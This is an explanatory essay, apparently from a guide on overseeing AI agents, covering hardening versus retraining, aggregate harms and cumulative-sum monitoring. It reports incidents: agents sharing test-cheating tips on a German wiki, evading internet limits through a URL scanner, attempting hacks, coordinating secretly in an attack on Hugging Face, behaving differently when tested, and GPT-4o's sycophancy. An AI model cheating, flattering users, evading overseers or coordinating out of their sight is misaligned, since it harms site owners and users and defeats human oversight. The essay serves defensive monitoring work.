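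A lower base rate changes which other safeguards are worth their cost. In the earlier example with 10 million actions a month, a tenfold fall would reduce the monthly harm from $50,000 to $5,000. Hardening would then cost $8,000 a month to prevent $4,500 of harm, so on average it would no longer be worth the money. Removing it would still be risky, because the next model could be worse, as Mythos 5 was in some respects. If the agent's workload also grew tenfold, the harm would return to $50,000 even with the better model.

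### Retraining compared with hardening

Retraining is much slower because the developer has to collect examples, train the model, test it and release it, which can take months. Most companies that run agents can't retrain the underlying model and have to wait for its developer. If one misunderstanding costs a company $1,000 a month, waiting three months for a better model costs $3,000. An engineer who narrows the agent's permissions within a day limits the loss to about $33.

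However, retraining changes how the model acts everywhere, whereas a restriction on one server protects only that server. A model that has learned to ask which branches the user means will ask on any server, and it may also be more careful on other people's websites, where the agent's owner can't install protections. If the same mistake costs 10,000 companies $100 a month each, none of them would spend $3,000 a month on hardening, but the developer could save them $1 million a month in total by correcting it once.

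Because training on one behavior can change others, it can spread the wrong lesson as easily as the right one, as happened when rewarding honesty produced disclaimers. By contrast, a rule that blocks branch deletions doesn't affect how the agent writes emails.

Hardening is also easier to verify. An engineer can try to delete a dummy record and see whether the database refuses. By the rule of three, showing that a model takes a harmful action less than once in 100,000 attempts requires about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to tasks like those in the trials. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the misalignment in the July incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the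 company less certain.

This is harder when models recognise a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internals during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. The share was 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might be more careful in tests than in real work, which would make the published rates of destructive action too low.

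Replays of real sessions should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, and a company that runs agents can make its own. It could save the record of each harmful action, cut it off just before the mistake, and run every new model from that point 20 times with simulated tools. If the new model still deletes a colleague's branch in four of the 20 runs, the server should keep blocking branch deletions. Finding no failures in 20 runs is weaker evidence, since that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

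## Harms that show only in the total

A developer who replays an agent's past failures tests one action at a time, but some harms don't appear in any single action. One small website can receive thousands of trivial edits, many copies of a model can make the same mistake, harmless steps can combine into an attack, and a chatbot can encourage someone's bad idea a little more each day. The earlier formulas can badly underestimate these harms because they add them up as if they were separate.

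### Many small burdens on one site

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. People had largely stopped using it when, in 2026, agents run by OpenAI began using it as a message board to share tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI was testing them on. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that when the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

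The researchers who uncovered the activity published a dataset that, according to TechSpot, covers 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names between May 11 and July 2. Each name made fewer than five edits on average, so a limit on each account might have stopped very little. But the wiki received an average of about 277 edits a day. If a volunteer needed half a minute to check and delete each one, the work would take more than two hours a day. If the same edits had been spread over 14,666 wikis, each wiki would have needed only half a minute of work in total.

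Larger sites can handle more scans. OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub over 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026). That averages about 180 scans a day, which the operators of a large site might not notice.

The burden can also fall on several organisations, none of which sees all of it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of queries that agents apparently sent through a service that scans web addresses for security problems, to get around limits on their internet access. Much of this activity seems to have come from agents looking up data for ordinary search tasks. When normal requests failed, agents tried to hack three public data providers: a university's digital library, the website Data USA and an Australian government health institute.

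Cable and colleagues describe the activity at each provider as minor and found no sign that any attempt succeeded, though their records are incomplete. They linked two of the three attempts to the agents that had used DseWiki. Each provider had evidence of only a few strange requests. The pattern was visible only in the scanning service's records or OpenAI's own logs.

### One error, many copies

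An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant does limited harm if the applicant can try elsewhere. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, the next employer will probably reject them too.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real resumes and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and job description, 75% would get none, because every firm would have the same ranking.

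Some of these rejections are correct, since accurate models would also agree about who is unsuited to a job. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is unlikely to find a firm whose model reaches a different result.

Using a variety of models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, they may therefore have a larger proportion of those mistakes in common.

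Studies from 2026 found the same tendency in other kinds of tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer.

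These studies tested answers, so the figures could differ for agents' actions, but the results are still a reason to be careful about relying on a second checker. If two classifiers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss about 3%. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, together they miss about 10%. An overseer can measure the combined miss rate by running both on the same known harmful actions and counting how many both miss.

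Copies of one agent can also make the same mistake at the same time. A supplier can usually manage if one customer pays late. But if 300 customers use the same agent and it misreads the due date on the supplier's invoices, the supplier may be unable to pay its staff that month.

### Harmless steps that combine

Sending a message and uploading a file are routine actions, but in July 2026 they helped OpenAI's agents coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a difficult cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One agent was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to a successor with more budget, which then assigned jobs to the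 other agents.

The break-in was serious, and a live check might have detected some of its later steps. Much of the preparation would have been harder to judge, because a single message may show only that one agent is sharing notes with another.

Permissions can combine in the same way. Suppose one agent can read salaries but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read salaries. If both can use the same folder, the first can leave the salaries there and the second can send them out of the company. The owner should remove the shared folder or set permissions for the two agents as if they were one.

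### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

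| Test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Apparently passed |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

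None of the tests in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague unease and the users' good ratings. It followed the ratings and later called that the wrong decision.

Judging replies one at a time would have helped little, because an agreeable reply is often the right one. Someone thinking of leaving a miserable job may need encouragement. The problem was how often the model encouraged people, and the effect over many conversations. A user who complains about the same colleague every evening might get a sympathetic answer each time and be much angrier by the end of the week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

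Users had been rating single replies, and their ratings probably made the problem worse. The update added a training signal based on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

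A count over many replies would have been far more useful. Suppose testers write prompts in which someone describes a rash plan, and the old version endorses 40% of the plans. If the new version endorses 50%, no single reply could show the increase, but the testers would need only about 390 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

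A rollback suited this problem because the fault affected the model's replies in general. OpenAI had no list of bad replies to correct and no tested way to pick them out, but it had an earlier version whose behaviour it knew. Retraining would have taken longer and could have introduced new faults. However, the rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when trial users like the model. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some new versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to block launches is probably the most important change, because in April the company released the model despite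 a warning from its own testers.

### Counting by victim and by session

To find harms like these, an overseer has to group the records before counting them. One way is to count all agents' actions on each website, person or account. In the DseWiki case, counting by agent name gives about five edits per name, while counting by website gives nearly 15,000. An overseer can see that a nearly abandoned wiki shouldn't be getting hundreds of edits a day without deciding whether any particular edit is harmful. Counting by person means recording whom agents contact, so an overseer might store only coded identifiers and totals to protect privacy.

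The overseer also needs to link sessions that belong together. A simple method is to give each task an identifier that every copy and helper agent inherits. If one task starts 200 sessions and each sends three emails, the log then shows 600 emails from one task. The software should attach the identifier, because an agent that chose its own could pick a new one each time.

Agents that coordinate across separate tasks won't share an identifier, so the overseer has to look for other connections, such as the same file, web page or unusual phrase. Outside volunteers had to use this method after the wiki report came out. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they searched for odd names and repeated phrases and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only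 a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. Fortune (2026) reported that the original researchers also found more, including signs of activity before and after the period they had first described.

Shared phrases are weak evidence that agents are related, because unrelated agents built on the same model may write alike. A company with full logs of its own agents can link them with much more confidence than volunteers can.

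### A chart for small, steady rises

The number of complaints varies from day to day, which can hide a small but lasting rise. A cumulative-sum chart, a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s for factory production, adds up the excess over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − expected − slack)

Here x(t) is the number of reports on day t, and S(t) is the running total of the excess. The slack is a margin that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't cancel out a later problem.

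Suppose the overseer expects 100 reports a day, sets the slack at 5, and wants an alarm when the total goes above 40. On day 3, a change to the agent raises the average to 115.

| Day | Reports | Reports minus 105 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 113 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 120 | 15 | 23 |
| 5 | 107 | 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 118 | 13 | 38 |
| 7 | 117 | 12 | 50 |

The alarm goes off on day 7, the fifth day of the rise. This delay is typical because the total grows by 10 a day on average.

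An alarm set to go off on any day with 130 or more reports would not have gone off all week. If daily counts vary only by chance, this alarm has about a 9% chance of going off on any one day at the higher average, and about a 38% chance over five days. The chart detects the increase faster without being more prone to false alarms, since both methods would produce roughly one a year while the average stayed at 100. The one-day alarm is better at catching a brief spike, because a single day with 140 reports would trigger it but add only 35 to the chart's running total. Both take few resources to run, so an overseer can use them together.

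The overseer should adjust the expected number of reports for the number of actions the agent takes. If the agent's workload grows by 10%, reports will probably grow too, and without this adjustment the chart will typically raise an alarm within a week or two even though the agent is no worse. But resetting the expected number too often can hide a slow increase. If the overseer resets it each week to the previous week's average, a rise of 1% a week stays within the slack, even though the number of reports grows by two-thirds in a year.

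The overseer also has to choose the right measure. Thumbs-down ratings might have fallen during the GPT-4o episode despite the harm. For an agent, complaints from other people and counts of repairs, such as restored branches, are safer measures because they don't depend on whether the agent's own user was pleased. After an alarm, a temporary cap can limit the total while someone looks for the cause.

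### Judging the system and compensating the person

Social media companies have long had to deal with huge numbers of small errors in deciding which posts to remove. Regulators often try to hold them to account by giving users more rights to appeal. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that this treats moderation like a court that hears one case at a time. Platforms make too many decisions too quickly for that, so Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". Douek argues that regulators should look instead at decisions companies make before any particular post comes up, such as how to design their systems.

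Douek gave several reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*. Errors are unavoidable at this scale, so a company has to choose which kind to accept. Early in the pandemic, for instance, Facebook's enforcement of a ban on mask advertisements also affected volunteers who were making masks. Some harms also can't be seen in any single post, as when many people harass one user.

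Appeals also give a distorted picture. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Facebook had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up.

Complaints about agents are probably lopsided in a similar way, because a user whose agent is blocked knows where to complain, while the moderator of a small wiki may not.

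Correcting one case may also leave its cause in place. A review of Douek's article in the online law journal Jotwell points out that a moderator can put a post back up without fixing the problems in training and design that led to its removal. Similarly, a deleted branch can be restored without fixing what caused the deletion.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick, a law professor whose work Douek had criticised, replies that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for years. Klonick agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little, but argues that individual decisions are essential parts of the system, and that treating the two approaches as alternatives could undo protections users have only recently won. Klonick also objects to letting a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" on people's speech. That objection is weaker for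 most harms caused by AI agents, since a regulator can count deleted files without judging anyone's opinions.

Another, simpler reason for individual redress is that a person who is harmed has a claim to help or compensation, whether or not it improves the system. If an agent deletes a researcher's only copy of a dataset, a lower deletion rate next month does not help that researcher. An overseer can use totals to decide what to change and still repair the cases that people report. Small harms are usually cheap to repair, and each report also improves the count of harms per victim.

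People can't ask for redress if they don't know who harmed them. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, and that no US law required the company to disclose it. The European Commission said it had received a report from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. The wiki's moderators might have guessed that OpenAI was responsible, since about half the accounts had names that referred to it, but anyone can choose such a name. A company that finds its agents crowding onto one site should tell the site's owner and offer to pay for the clean-up.
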